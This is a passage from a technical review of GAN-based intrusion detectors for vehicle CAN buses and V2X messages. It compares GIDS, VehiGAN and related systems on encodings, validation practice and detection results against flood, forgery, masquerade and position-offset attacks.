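None of the four systems was developed entirely without abnormal data. The second discriminator in GIDS learned its weights from normal data alone, but its designers tried windows of 32 to 128 messages and kept 64 because accuracy peaked there. Measuring accuracy on attacks requires attack data, and the only attack types they describe are the four they used for testing.

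VehiGAN trained 60 critics and ranked them by average score across every attack in the validation set. The choice of critics mattered because different critics performed very differently on the same attack. The paper explicitly assumes that the defender has representative attack recordings. It does not report withholding any of the 35 tested attacks from the validation set, so its results do not show how the system handles an unseen attack.

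Kim, Im and colleagues kept the withheld attack type out of training but used it to compare window sizes. When they withheld flood attacks, the F1 score was 46.8% with 16 messages per window and 99.4% with 64. Nobody could make that comparison for an attack that doesn't exist yet. The leak probably did little harm, since the results for any three of the four attack types would also have favoured 64.

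OpenGAN provides the best evidence on why researchers keep using abnormal data. Kong and Ramanan tried using the last checkpoint (saved version) of the discriminator and the one with the lowest training error, but neither worked. As the theory suggests, a checkpoint's success at telling real data from fakes did not predict its success at telling normal data from real outliers. They found it crucial to choose the checkpoint by testing on real outliers. On Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, they held out ten images for this.

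The outliers used to choose the discriminator's checkpoint could matter a great deal. In one experiment, the normal data was a varied set of small photographs, and the test outliers were handwritten digits. A discriminator working on raw pixels reached an AUROC of 0.550 when the checkpoint was chosen using other photographs, and 0.993 when it was chosen using pictures of house numbers. The difference nearly vanished, at 0.997 and 0.996, when the discriminator worked on features from a network already trained to classify images. These tests come closest to detecting something truly unseen, because the outliers used to choose the checkpoint came from a different collection than the test outliers.

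A threshold can be set without attack data. Hanselmann and colleagues held out a small part of the normal recordings from training and set each signal's threshold at the 99.99th percentile of the errors on that part. Choosing among discriminators without attack data is harder. If an engineer uses attacks to choose, an accurate description would be "trained on normal data, selected with these attacks", followed by a list of the attacks.

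### Why real vehicle data is scarce

Anyone can record raw CAN messages through a car's diagnostic port. Interpreting them requires the CAN matrix, a table that shows which bits hold which signal for each message identifier. Manufacturers define these fields differently and generally treat the matrix as their property. Hanselmann and colleagues, who worked at the Bosch group, could decode the signals of their test vehicle, but the dataset they published is synthetic.

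Outsiders can train the discriminator without the CAN matrix. GIDS uses only the identifiers, and Kim, Im and colleagues feed in the raw bytes. But when outsiders check the recordings before training, it is hard to tell without the matrix whether a wheel-speed sensor was stuck during the trip.

Public recordings are valuable, and researchers reuse them for years. Seo and colleagues put their Sonata data online, and Kim, Im and colleagues were still using data from that car in 2026. Kim, Im and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one vehicle platform and that other vehicles remain untested.

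Companies that run fleets have plenty of camera and LiDAR data, but they rarely share much of it, and even they lack the unusual cases. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the self-driving company Waymo, write in *Sensor2Sensor* that fleet data covers a limited range of places and rare behaviours, and that waiting for rare events to happen on the road is prohibitively expensive. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the shortage of real V2X attack data to how few V2X systems are in use.

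### Simulated and generated data as a substitute

Researchers usually get around the shortage by simulating data. VehiGAN's entire dataset came from a simulator of Boston traffic, which produced 1,018,098 normal messages from 475 vehicles. At the standard ten messages a second, that is about 28 hours of driving, or an average of three and a half minutes per vehicle.

The simulator also produced noisy acceleration values for normally behaving vehicles. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that this noise hampered training and explains why VehiGAN was poor at detecting some false acceleration values. The ten-critic version had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, when an attacker reported a constant acceleration.

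The explanation is only partly convincing. An autoencoder trained on the same noisy features scored 1.00 on that attack, so the data contained enough information to detect it. Shahriar and colleagues suspect that Wasserstein GANs are more sensitive to noise than autoencoders, but they did not test this by retraining without the noise. They also did not run the detector on real messages, where a network that has learned to treat the simulator's jitter as normal could well flag a car for accelerating smoothly.

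In *Security Analysis against Spoofing Attacks for Distributed UAVs* (2020), Kim, Nalluri and colleagues tested whether a GAN could enlarge a drone dataset that was too small. They simulated a drone that rises 10 metres, circles and lands, and recorded 15 values at each step from its motion sensors and satellite positioning. They trained three kinds of GAN to generate four-second stretches of sensor data. They then measured how much the generated data varied, how close the nearest generated stretch came to each stretch of the simulated flight, and whether the positions traced a plausible path.

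One GAN produced nearly identical samples, a sign of mode collapse. The Wasserstein GAN produced varied samples, but their positions looked random. An ordinary GAN came closest to the flight path, though Kim, Nalluri and colleagues still judged it inadequate for enlarging the dataset. All three did worst at lift-off, the start and end of circling, and landing. These phase changes take up little of each flight, so the GANs had few examples of them.

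The researchers did not train a detector on the enlarged dataset, so their conclusion rests on the quality of the generated data. Still, the drone's mission was very simple and its sensor data was simulated, so there is little reason to expect better results from a GAN trained on a few trips through city traffic. Their separate anomaly detector, which predicts the drone's next position, also raised false alarms at lift-off and landing, so transitions like these need extra recording time.

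A more basic objection to using a GAN's fakes as normal data is that the generator has learned only from the existing recordings, so it has no information about the missing season or road. Labeling its output as real during training also teaches the discriminator to accept the generator's mistakes.

Generated data makes more sense for adding abnormal examples than normal ones. In *GAN-Augmented and LLM-Enhanced Intrusion Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, Andrushkevich, Pooranian and colleagues (2026) found that GAN-generated data made a CAN detector more stable when they trained it with as little as 10% of the attack data.

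*Sensor2Sensor* is a more promising way to fill gaps in normal data because it starts from real events. It converts ordinary dashcam video into the eight camera views and LiDAR point cloud that a particular self-driving car would have recorded. To get matched pairs for training, Wang, Sun and colleagues reconstructed about 100,000 ten-second scenes in 3D from their own vehicles' logs and rendered each as a dashcam would have filmed it. They intend the output for training and testing driving software, and they measured how realistic it looks.

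Footage converted to show a snowstorm may have convincing snow but lack the noise of the actual camera, which a detector for a failing camera depends on. Before adding such footage to the real data, an engineer could train a classifier to separate it from the vehicle's own footage. If the classifier does so easily, adding the converted footage would lead the discriminator to treat the converter's artefacts as normal.

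## Building a detector for messages on the vehicle's internal network

Control units on the CAN bus send most of their messages at fixed intervals, so normal traffic has a very repetitive pattern that a discriminator can learn. *A survey of learning-based intrusion detection systems for in-vehicle networks* (Althunayyan, Javed and Rana, 2026) describes a real attack on the bus, in which thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 without its key. They reached the bus through exposed wiring at the front of the car and injected signals that let them in and started the engine.

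### How GIDS encodes the traffic

Seo and colleagues designed their detector, GIDS, to read only the identifiers of the messages and not their contents, because they worried that a network processing every bit of the traffic would be too slow.

An identifier in the standard CAN format has 11 bits, which fit into three hexadecimal digits, such as 2a0. GIDS uses one-hot encoding to replace each digit with 16 values, one for each possible digit from 0 to f, with a 1 for the actual digit and 0 for the rest. Each identifier therefore takes up 48 values, and a window of 64 consecutive messages becomes a grid of 64 rows and 48 columns, which Seo and colleagues call a CAN image. Of its 3,072 values, 192 are ones.

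They also tried a grid of plain binary digits. With this input, the detector's outputs spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas with one-hot encoding a single threshold separated most attack windows from normal ones. A likely reason is that binary encoding creates false similarities between digits. The digits 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) differ in all four places, but 8 and 9 (1001) differ in only one. In one-hot form, any two different digits differ in exactly two places.

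The attacks came from the same Hyundai Sonata as the normal data. Seo and colleagues connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to the diagnostic port under the steering wheel and launched four attacks:

- flooding the bus with messages that had identifier 000, which has the highest priority, every 0.3 milliseconds
- sending messages with random identifiers and contents every 0.5 milliseconds
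- sending forged engine-speed messages every millisecond
- sending forged gear messages every millisecond

All four attacks add a lot of messages, which changes the sequence of identifiers. For example, if the genuine engine-speed message arrives every 10 milliseconds and the attacker sends ten forged copies in each interval, the engine-speed identifier appears eleven times as often as usual. A detector can pick up this change without using the engine-speed values in the forged messages.

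### Two discriminators in a cascade

GIDS contains two discriminators. The known-attack discriminator learns, without a generator, from normal windows and windows from one type of attack. The GAN discriminator learns from normal windows and a generator's fakes. It has three fully connected layers, and the generator has five layers that expand random noise into a full CAN image. The normal messages in the training data make about 18,300 windows if the windows don't overlap.

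The table gives the detection rates, in percent. A window counts as an attack if it contains at least one injected message.

| Discriminator and training data | Floods | Random messages | Forged engine speed | Forged gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-attack, trained on floods | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Known-attack, trained on random messages | 2.0 | 98.7 | 33.0 | 1.9 |
| Known-attack, trained on forged engine speed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
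| Known-attack, trained on forged gear | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| GAN, trained on normal data and fakes | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 |

The known-attack discriminator seems to have learned particular identifiers instead of general signs of an attack. After training on forged engine-speed messages, it caught none of the forged gear messages, although Seo and colleagues injected both at the same rate and in the same way.

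The GAN discriminator, whose weights were trained only on normal data and generated fakes, detected at least 96.5% of every attack type, with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. Its precision was between 96.8% and 98.3%, but attacks made up roughly 30% to 45% of the windows in the test recordings. Precision would be far lower in ordinary driving, where attacks are much rarer.

The theory of the best discriminator doesn't predict such a good result. The formula for D* determines the output only where normal windows or fakes occur, and attack windows may lie in neither region. Normal and attack windows also contain only zeros and ones, while the generator's last layer can output any value between −1 and 1. A discriminator could therefore recognize the fakes by their in-between values and accept every attack window as real.

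The detection rates show that the GAN discriminator learned more than this shortcut. One reason may be that Seo and colleagues wanted the discriminator to beat the generator in the end. A generator that keeps losing produces windows with wrong identifiers in the wrong order, which probably resemble traffic under attack more than a perfect copy of normal traffic would. They also chose the networks and the window size based on results on attacks, which may have favoured a version that happened to work.

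On the vehicle, GIDS first passes each window to the known-attack discriminator and raises an alarm if the output is below a threshold. Otherwise, it passes the window to the GAN discriminator and raises an alarm if that output is below 0.1.

This cascade raises an alarm if either discriminator does. The known-attack discriminator can add detections, but it can't remove the GAN discriminator's false alarms. Its possible benefit is small. It could raise the detection rate for forged gear messages from 96.5% to nearly 100%, but would add almost nothing for a new type of attack. Seo and colleagues published results for the two discriminators separately but none for the cascade.

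### Passing only the doubtful windows on

An engineer building GIDS has to decide which attack the known-attack discriminator should learn. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CAN Bus Intrusion Detection based on Auxiliary Classifier GAN and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid this choice with a classifier that learns all known attacks at once and identifies the type of attack it detects. Knowing the type is useful because the right response to a flood of messages may be the wrong one for a forged gear message.

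Their discriminator has one shared body with two outputs. The attack classifier labels each window as normal traffic or one of the known attacks. The real-or-fake classifier predicts whether the window was recorded or generated. The generator receives a class label along with random noise and makes a fake window of that class.

All the real data in GIDS is normal. Zhao and colleagues also include known attacks in the real data, so their real-or-fake classifier should accept a window of forged gear messages as real. They interpret "fake" as a sign of an unknown attack.

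The detector handles a window in three steps:

1. The attack classifier gives a probability for each known class. If the highest probability is at least 0.995, the detector accepts that class.
2. Otherwise the real-or-fake classifier examines the window. If it judges the window fake, the detector reports an unknown attack.
3. If it judges the window real, the detector accepts the most probable class after all.

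Zhao and colleagues used the Sonata recordings with the one-hot encoding from GIDS and windows of 48 messages. They trained on 10,000 windows each of normal traffic, random messages, forged engine speed and forged gear. They withheld floods from training to serve as the unknown attack, then tested on 5,000 windows of each of the five classes. The table shows, in percent, how well their full method and three simpler ones labeled floods as "unknown attack".

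| Method | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier; low confidence means unknown attack | 67.1 | 74.6 | 70.7 |
| GAN-trained attack classifier; low confidence means unknown attack | 94.2 | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| Real-or-fake check on every window classified as normal | 86.7 | 99.9 | 92.8 |
| Real-or-fake check on every low-confidence window (the full method) | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

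The ordinary classifier had the same design as the discriminator but was trained without a generator. Zhao and colleagues mention that neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, which fits the classifier's low detection rate. Training the same design in a GAN raised the detection rate by 27 percentage points, even without the real-or-fake check. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to the many extra training examples from the generator.

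The third method detects floods better than it appears to. The attack classifier mistook 607 of the 5,000 flood windows for known attacks, so they never reached the real-or-fake check. The driver would still have received an alarm, but it would have named the wrong attack. Only 60 windows passed as normal, so this method would have raised an alarm for 98.8% of the flood windows, about the same as the full method. The full method's advantage over it is therefore mainly in naming attacks.

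The cascade also depends more on the real-or-fake classifier than its design suggests. At a threshold of 0.995, the attack classifier passed 4,994 of the 5,000 flood windows, but also 4,068 of the 5,000 normal ones, to the real-or-fake classifier, which wrongly labeled only 18 real windows as fake. When Zhao and colleagues sent every window to the real-or-fake classifier, the F1 score averaged over all five classes fell only from 99.2% to 98.5%.

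They used a tenth of the training data, which contained no floods, to choose which saved version of the network to keep. This is better practice than choosing by results on the withheld attack. But they picked the confidence threshold by trying values with floods as the unknown attack, so floods were not strictly an unseen attack. With a threshold of 0.94 instead of 0.995, the full method detected 95.3% of floods.

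A flood is also an easy unknown attack to detect, since a rule that looks for identifier 000 would catch it. Zhao and colleagues say they got similar results when they withheld other attacks, but they give no figures.

### Labelling the fakes as attacks

In June 2026, Kim, Im and colleagues published a semi-supervised GAN that has a single discriminator and uses "fake" in yet another sense. They encode each message as nine numbers between 0 and 255, one for the identifier and one for each of the eight content bytes, and turn each window of 64 messages into a small greyscale picture.

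The training has three phases:

1. The discriminator learns from 5% of the data, with a label on each window. Its target output is 0 for normal windows and 1 for attacks.
2. It continues with a further 25% of the data and with the generator's fakes. The target is still 0 for normal windows and 1 for known attacks, and it is also 1 for fakes.
3. The generator learns to produce windows that the discriminator scores near 0, as if they were normal.

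In GIDS, the discriminator estimates the probability that a window is a real recording. It is trained without attacks, and the engineer assumes that a window that doesn't look real is an attack. Kim, Im and colleagues build this assumption into the training by labeling both known attacks and fakes as attacks, so their discriminator estimates the probability of an attack.

The difference shows up in the best possible output. Let p_normal be the density of normal windows, p_known that of the known attacks and p_g that of the fakes. Giving the three parts of the phase 2 objective equal weight, and setting its derivative to zero as before, gives

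$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{known}}(x) + p_g(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x) + p_{\text{known}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

This is 1 minus the formula for Tian and colleagues' GAN, which also grouped known anomalies with the fakes. The output is above 0.5 where known attacks and fakes together are more common than normal windows, so 0.5 is a natural threshold. Kim, Im and colleagues chose it in advance, whereas Seo and colleagues had to find their threshold of 0.1 by experiment.

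The formula also implies that the second and third phases conflict, because improving the generator might make the detector worse. If the generator succeeded completely, p_g would equal p_normal, and the output for a normal window unlike any known attack would be exactly 0.5, which is the threshold. The generator evidently stayed well short of perfect in the experiments, since more than 99% of alarms were correct.

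Kim, Im and colleagues say the method needs labels for only 5% of the data, arguing that phase 2 refines the boundary without assigning new labels. But the phase 2 objective averages separately over normal windows and known attacks, so someone must already know which windows are which. The labelling effort therefore looks closer to 30% of the data than to 5%.

### Results on withheld attacks

Kim, Im and colleagues withheld each of the four Sonata attacks in turn, trained the detector on the other three, and repeated each experiment ten times from different random starting weights. On the withheld attacks, accuracy averaged 99.73% and the F1 score averaged 99.63%. The F1 score was lowest for floods, at 99.42%, and highest for forged engine speed, at 99.75%. Its standard deviation across runs was at most 0.18 percentage points.

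They also reran Hoang and Kim's 2022 convolutional adversarial autoencoder (CAAE). In its original test, CAAE's training data had included unlabelled examples of the supposedly unknown attack. Without those examples, its F1 score on the random-message attack was 78.70%, against 99.69% for the new method. CAAE flagged only 65% of those attack windows, though nearly all its alarms were correct. It did well on the other three attacks and was slightly ahead of the new method on flood attacks, at 99.56%.

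The comparison with GIDS is weaker. Kim, Im and colleagues took the GIDS results from the original paper, so the two detectors may have had different test windows. The GAN discriminator in GIDS also had a harder task, because it trained on no attacks.

It is unclear how much the generator contributed to these results. Kim, Im and colleagues did not test a version trained without the generator's fakes, and a classifier trained on three attacks may recognize the fourth without them. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that GAN training does help, since their ordinary classifier caught only 67% of the withheld floods. However, that classifier received only message identifiers, while the discriminator of Kim, Im and colleagues also received message contents.

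In the Sonata recordings, the message contents may make the attacks too easy to detect. Zhao and colleagues argue that the attack messages had random contents, which gives any detector that uses contents an unfair advantage over one that uses only identifiers. Kim, Im and colleagues describe the flood messages as filled with zeros, which would be no harder to recognize. A careful attacker would instead copy contents from normal traffic.

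Detectors for other networks often lose more accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. In *TIPSO-GAN*, Akpaku, Chen and Ofoeda (2026) trained a GAN-based detector on internet traffic and reached F1 scores of about 99%. The score fell to 92.3% when they withheld whole families of attacks, and to between 79% and 83% when they trained on one dataset and tested on another. The detector of Kim, Im and colleagues did about as well on withheld attacks as on familiar ones, but all its data came from one car.

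### False values in normal messages

GIDS and the detector by Zhao and colleagues read only identifiers. If two windows contain the same identifiers in the same order, their encodings are identical. The discriminator therefore gives them the same score however well it is trained, and no threshold can separate them.

A masquerade attack leaves the normal sequence of identifiers unchanged, so an identifier-only detector can't detect it, even if the forged messages give a speed of 30 km/h when the car is travelling at 90. The detector misses a failing wheel-speed sensor for the same reason, though it could detect a control unit that stops sending.

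*Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) describes the same limit in an autoencoder that reads only identifiers. The researchers paired it with a second network that also reads contents and learns from labelled attacks, so it can identify forged contents that resemble an attack in its training data. They don't guarantee that the pair will detect an unseen attack that changes only the contents, which is where a detector trained on normal data would be most useful.

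Zhao and colleagues still make a reasonable case for using identifiers alone. The detector has less to process and doesn't depend on message length, which can reach 64 bytes in CAN FD and 2,048 in CAN XL, two newer versions of the protocol. Message contents also vary with the driver. A detector trained on a cautious driver's engine speeds may raise false alarms when a racing driver takes the wheel, but the sequence of identifiers should barely change.

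Engineers who do include contents must decide how to encode them, and each choice loses or adds something:

| System | Values per message | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| GIDS; Zhao and colleagues | 48 | Identifier, one-hot by digit |
| Kim, Im and colleagues | 9 | Identifier scaled to one number; eight content bytes |
| CANMentor | 76 | Identifier and contents bit by bit; time since the previous message |

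Kim, Im and colleagues chose their compact encoding partly because one-hot encoding grows with the length of the identifier. The growth is modest if each digit has its own 16 values, as in GIDS. A 29-bit identifier, which CAN's extended format uses, would need 128 values instead of the 48 for an 11-bit one. Their own encoding gives about eight neighbouring 11-bit identifiers the same grey value, or about two million in the extended format. An attacker could therefore use an identifier close to a genuine one, and the detector would have to notice from the messages' contents and timing.

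*CANMentor* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoding that keeps every bit and adds the time between messages, so a discriminator could in principle use all three kinds of evidence. However, the system doesn't use its discriminator as a detector. It uses a small classifier in the vehicle, with a large language model in the cloud to help with difficult windows. To avoid uploading the original messages, a generator in the vehicle alters each window before sending it. The discriminator, a Wasserstein critic, trains the generator to keep the altered windows realistic. The paper also describes FedGAN-ID, which uses a GAN to create attack examples for training other detectors.

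### Detectors for better disguised attacks

Two detectors from the same research group target attacks that GIDS was not designed for. *GVIDS* (2022) trains a GAN-based model to judge whether each CAN message is legitimate. The researchers tested it on two real vehicles against forged messages, masquerade attacks and bus-off attacks, which exploit the protocol's error handling to shut down a control unit. They also invented an attack called same origin method execution (SOME), whose messages have the same characteristics as normal ones.

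GVIDS had an average accuracy of 96.64%, but this average combines easy attacks with hard ones and does not show the detection rate for masquerade or SOME attacks. A more informative result is that the values of the identifiers did not affect its performance, because a detector that relies on familiar identifiers would need retraining for each vehicle model.

*GPIDS* (2024) extends the tests to four vehicles and adds replay attacks, in which the attacker records genuine messages and sends them again later. It also explains that some attacks are hard to notice because they imitate the traffic volume, voltage and clock skew of normal messages. Clock skew is the slight drift in timing that comes from each control unit's own clock. Some other detectors use voltage and clock skew to identify which unit sent a message, so imitating them defeats a check that works against simpler forgeries.

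Zhao and colleagues describe a 2021 system by Xie and colleagues that uses the CAN matrix to group all messages from the same sender before passing them to a GAN-based classifier. This puts related values side by side, but building the system requires access to the matrix.

Andrushkevich and colleagues turn message identifiers, lengths and contents into images, then use the discriminator to reduce each image to a short list of features, ignoring its final score. A small classifier trained on limited labels sorts the features into normal and attack, and a language model explains the alarms in plain words. Accuracy was above 99% on two public datasets, including the Sonata recordings. This fits the earlier evidence from images that a discriminator's internal activations can hold more information than its output. But the classifier learns from labelled attacks, so the result is not evidence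 that the system detects attacks it wasn't trained on.

The Sonata recordings contain no masquerade attacks, so good results on them can't show whether a detector catches false values. ROAD, another public collection of CAN recordings, does contain them. *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) tested a detector on all of ROAD's masquerade attacks. The detector is a classifier rather than a GAN, and it represents the traffic as a graph of which message follows which, with simple statistics about the signal values attached. The researchers kept overlapping windows from falling into both the training and test data.

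The AUROC ranged from 0.831 to 0.999 across five types of masquerade attack. Detection worked well when the false values were far from the true ones. Detection also depended on how often the vehicle normally sends the forged message.

Short windows work poorly for infrequent messages. At the Sonata's rate of 1,954 messages a second, a window of 64 messages lasts about 33 milliseconds. A message that arrives every 100 milliseconds appears in only about a third of the windows, and never twice in the same one, so a discriminator that examines one window at a time can't detect that the speed in such a message has suddenly dropped from 90 to 30 km/h.

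CANet, the autoencoder by Hanselmann and colleagues, avoids the problem by giving each identifier its own recurrent network, which retains information from earlier messages. It then combines the networks' outputs, so it can also detect contradictions between signals from different messages. A GAN can work on the same kind of data if an engineer first decodes the messages, then trains it on sequences of speed, steering angle and acceleration instead of raw traffic.

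## Building a detector for vehicle motion data

A V2X message contains the sender's position, speed, heading, acceleration and yaw rate, which is how fast the vehicle is turning. The survey *Machine Learning to Secure Wheels* points out that a valid signature doesn't stop the sender from lying or reporting a faulty measurement. Adaptive cruise control has a similar problem inside a car, because it must rely on the measured distance to the car ahead.

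A single false value, such as a speed of 50 km/h, often looks normal on its own. But the values have to agree with one another, since a car's speed and heading determine where it will be a tenth of a second later. A detector can therefore test whether the reported motion is physically consistent.

### Comparing speed with position

VehiGAN, an ensemble of Wasserstein critics by Shahriar and colleagues, uses the heading θ to split the speed v in each message into two components, v cos θ along the map's x-axis and v sin θ along its y-axis. Speed alone has no direction, so it can't be compared directly with the vehicle's movement on the map, but these components can. VehiGAN splits the acceleration, heading and yaw rate in the same way.

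A car driving at 20 m/s with a heading 30° from the x-axis moves along that axis at 20 × cos 30°, or 17.3 m/s. It should therefore travel 1.73 metres along the axis in the 0.1 seconds between two messages. The table compares this distance with the movement between the two reported positions when an attacker falsifies different values.

| What the attacker falsifies | Movement implied by speed and heading (m) | Movement between reported positions (m) |
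|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Speed: 5 m/s instead of 20 | 0.43 | 1.73 |
| Heading: reversed | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| Position: second message 5 m too far along | 1.73 | 6.73 |
| Position: every message 30 m too far along | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The comparison exposes the false speed, the false heading and the sudden jump, but not the constant shift.

To turn this into a fixed rule, an engineer would have to decide how large a mismatch to allow. If a satellite receiver's error changes by half a metre between two messages, the speed calculated from the positions is wrong by 5 m/s. Over ten messages, the same change causes an error of only about 0.6 m/s. VehiGAN gives the critic both quantities over a window of ten messages, and the critic learns how much they normally differ.

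Each message contributes 12 features, the x and y components of six quantities: change of position, velocity, change of velocity, acceleration, change of heading and yaw rate. A window of ten messages spans about a second and contains 120 values, compared with 3,072 in a CAN image for GIDS. Every new message from a vehicle produces a new window.

Shahriar and colleagues list the relations that should hold between these features, such as that the change in velocity equals acceleration times elapsed time. As written, the relations are exact only on a straight road. When a car takes a bend at a constant 20 m/s, its acceleration along the direction of travel is zero, but the x and y components of its velocity keep changing. The critic's inputs include the yaw rate and the direction of travel, so it can learn the correct relation, but only if the training data contains enough bends.

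### Choosing and averaging the critics

Shahriar and colleagues trained 60 critics, one for each combination of five noise vector sizes, three network depths and four training lengths. They ranked the critics on the validation attacks and kept the best m. For each decision, VehiGAN picks k of those m critics at random, averages their outputs and reverses the sign to get the anomaly score. It also averages their thresholds. With m = 10 and k = 5, there are 252 combinations, which makes it harder for an attacker to tailor a perturbation to the critics in use.

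The best single critic had an average AUROC of 0.86 over all the attacks. Averaging the best five raised this to 0.89, and using ten brought no further gain. Drawing one critic at random from the best ten lowered it to 0.83. Random drawing reduces accuracy unless the detector draws at least about half of the candidate critics.

The averaging formula does not rescale the critics' outputs, so one critic with a wide range of outputs could dominate the average. Wang and colleagues found that their image detector's ensemble worked better when they rescaled the outputs first.

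A single critic is fast enough to keep up with one vehicle sending a message every 100 milliseconds. On a desktop processor, the standard version took about 40 milliseconds per window and a lightweight version less than 0.4. Dense traffic would require the lightweight version, because fifty neighbouring vehicles send 500 messages a second. Even then, scoring each new window with five lightweight critics one at a time could take up to a full second of processor time every second.

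### Results on 35 types of attack

VehiGAN was trained on about a million simulated normal messages. The test dataset has 2,641,309 messages and covers 35 types of attack, with a quarter of the simulated vehicles sending false messages throughout. In 29 of these attacks, the attacker falsifies one quantity, for example by sending random values, a constant value or the true value plus an offset. In the other six, the attacker falsifies heading and yaw rate together so that they agree.

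Shahriar and colleagues compared VehiGAN with several standard detectors, including an autoencoder and a Gaussian mixture. They trained the autoencoder separately on the raw message fields and on the 12 features. The Gaussian mixture describes normal data as a sum of bell curves and flags whatever is improbable under them. The table gives the average AUROC for each group of attacks, calculated from their published scores, with VehiGAN using ten critics.

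| Falsified quantity (number of attacks) | VehiGAN | Autoencoder, 12 features | Gaussian mixture, 12 features | Autoencoder, raw fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (4) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Speed (6) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Acceleration, random or constant (4) | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Acceleration, extreme (2) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heading (7) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
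| Yaw rate (6) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Heading and yaw rate (6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| All 35 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The original paper and the 2025 journal version by Shahriar and colleagues both report that VehiGAN did best on 20 of the 35 attacks. Yet its average score is lower than those of two simpler detectors. Both results are correct because a count of wins ignores the size of each win. With scores rounded to two decimals, VehiGAN beat every other type of detector on only seven attacks, by 0.03 to 0.09. On the other 13 it tied for first, usually because several detectors scored 1.00.

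VehiGAN lost by much larger margins on the four attacks with random or constant acceleration values, scoring between 0.41 and 0.61 while the autoencoder on the same features scored between 0.92 and 1.00. The simulator's noise may have hampered VehiGAN's training there. Without those four attacks, VehiGAN practically ties with the other two detectors, averaging 0.94 to their 0.93.

VehiGAN also had an advantage in the comparison because its critics were chosen using attack data, and Shahriar and colleagues describe no similar selection for the other detectors.

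They recommend VehiGAN especially for the six attacks on heading and yaw rate together, but the three detectors that use the 12 features perform about equally on those attacks. VehiGAN's lead is on attacks that falsify only the heading. No detector was perfect even on reversed headings, where VehiGAN scored 0.91 and the autoencoder 0.86, although the table of movements shows a mismatch of almost 3.5 metres. Stationary cars are a likely reason, because a car waiting at a light has zero velocity whichever way it claims to be facing, so a false heading is consistent with its velocity. If a fifth of the attack windows came from stationary cars and scored like average normal data, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.90.

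The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of detector. The autoencoder's average AUROC rose from 0.66 on the raw fields to 0.93 on the 12 features, nine times the gain from averaging critics. The clearest improvement was on an attack that adds a random offset to each position, where its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 1.00. An offset of a few metres is small compared with a map several kilometres wide, but it is several times the distance a car covers in a tenth of a second.

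An engineer with limited time should build the physical features and test an autoencoder or a Gaussian mixture on them before training a GAN.

### False reports that obey the laws of motion

All the detectors failed on the constant position offset, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.53. VehiGAN failed because it uses only changes in position, and adding 30 metres to every position leaves those changes the same. Every critic therefore gives the shifted window the same score as the true one. The attackers also sent false positions from the start of each trip, so there was no sudden jump to detect. Reflected satellite signals can cause the same offset without an attacker.

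Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding the raw positions to the features or checking the positions against a map. Raw positions alone look unpromising, since the autoencoder trained on the raw fields also scored only 0.51. A map would reveal a car that reports a position inside a building, but not one that falsely reports being in the next lane. In *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), Zhang, Mao and Feng recommend roadside sensors as an independent check on vehicle behavior. For example, a camera could show that a lane is empty when a message reports a car there, even if the message is internally consistent.

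*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) includes another attack of this kind, in which a vehicle sends correct values late. If the delay is constant, each position is still consistent with the previous one, but a car at 30 m/s appears 30 metres behind its true position for every second of delay. The receiver can detect the error only if it can verify when the values were measured or see the car.

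An attacker can also pose as many vehicles at once, perhaps to fake a traffic jam. This is called a Sybil attack. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a defence in which each vehicle first scores messages against its own model of normal traffic. A Sybil attacker's messages pass this check if each is plausible by itself, so a second level compares data from many vehicles. VehiGAN scores each sender separately, so it would have the same weakness as the first level. An attacker who copies the output of a driving simulator could send a coherent trip for every fake vehicle.

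### Subtle attacks on adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead and the relative speed, then chooses an acceleration. In *Detecting Stealthy Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles via Generative Adversarial Networks*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) looked for attacks too mild to cause a crash. Stern explains in *Cybersecurity for Mixed-autonomy Traffic* that these attacks still matter because compromised cars that brake and accelerate sporadically can set off traffic jams, and it may not be obvious which cars are responsible.

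The 2022 study covered two scenarios. In one, the attacker tampers with the car's control commands. In the other, the attacker feeds it false sensor measurements. If s is the gap, v the car's speed and Δv the relative speed, and the normal acceleration is a = f(s, v, Δv), the two attacks are

$$a = f(s, v, \Delta v) + \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad a = f(s+\lambda_1,\; v,\; \Delta v+\lambda_2)$$

where ξ, λ₁ and λ₂ are the attacker's additions. The researchers tested their GAN on simulated trajectories and on recordings of real cars with adaptive cruise control, into which they inserted false sensor data. They concluded that it could detect the attacks from a short stretch of driving.

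A year later, the same group published *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2023), with a new network and more detailed results. It adds a third attack, which floods the car's communications and delays its measurements by a second. All the data came from a simulated ring road with 20 vehicles. In the main example, ten had adaptive cruise control and five of those were under attack.

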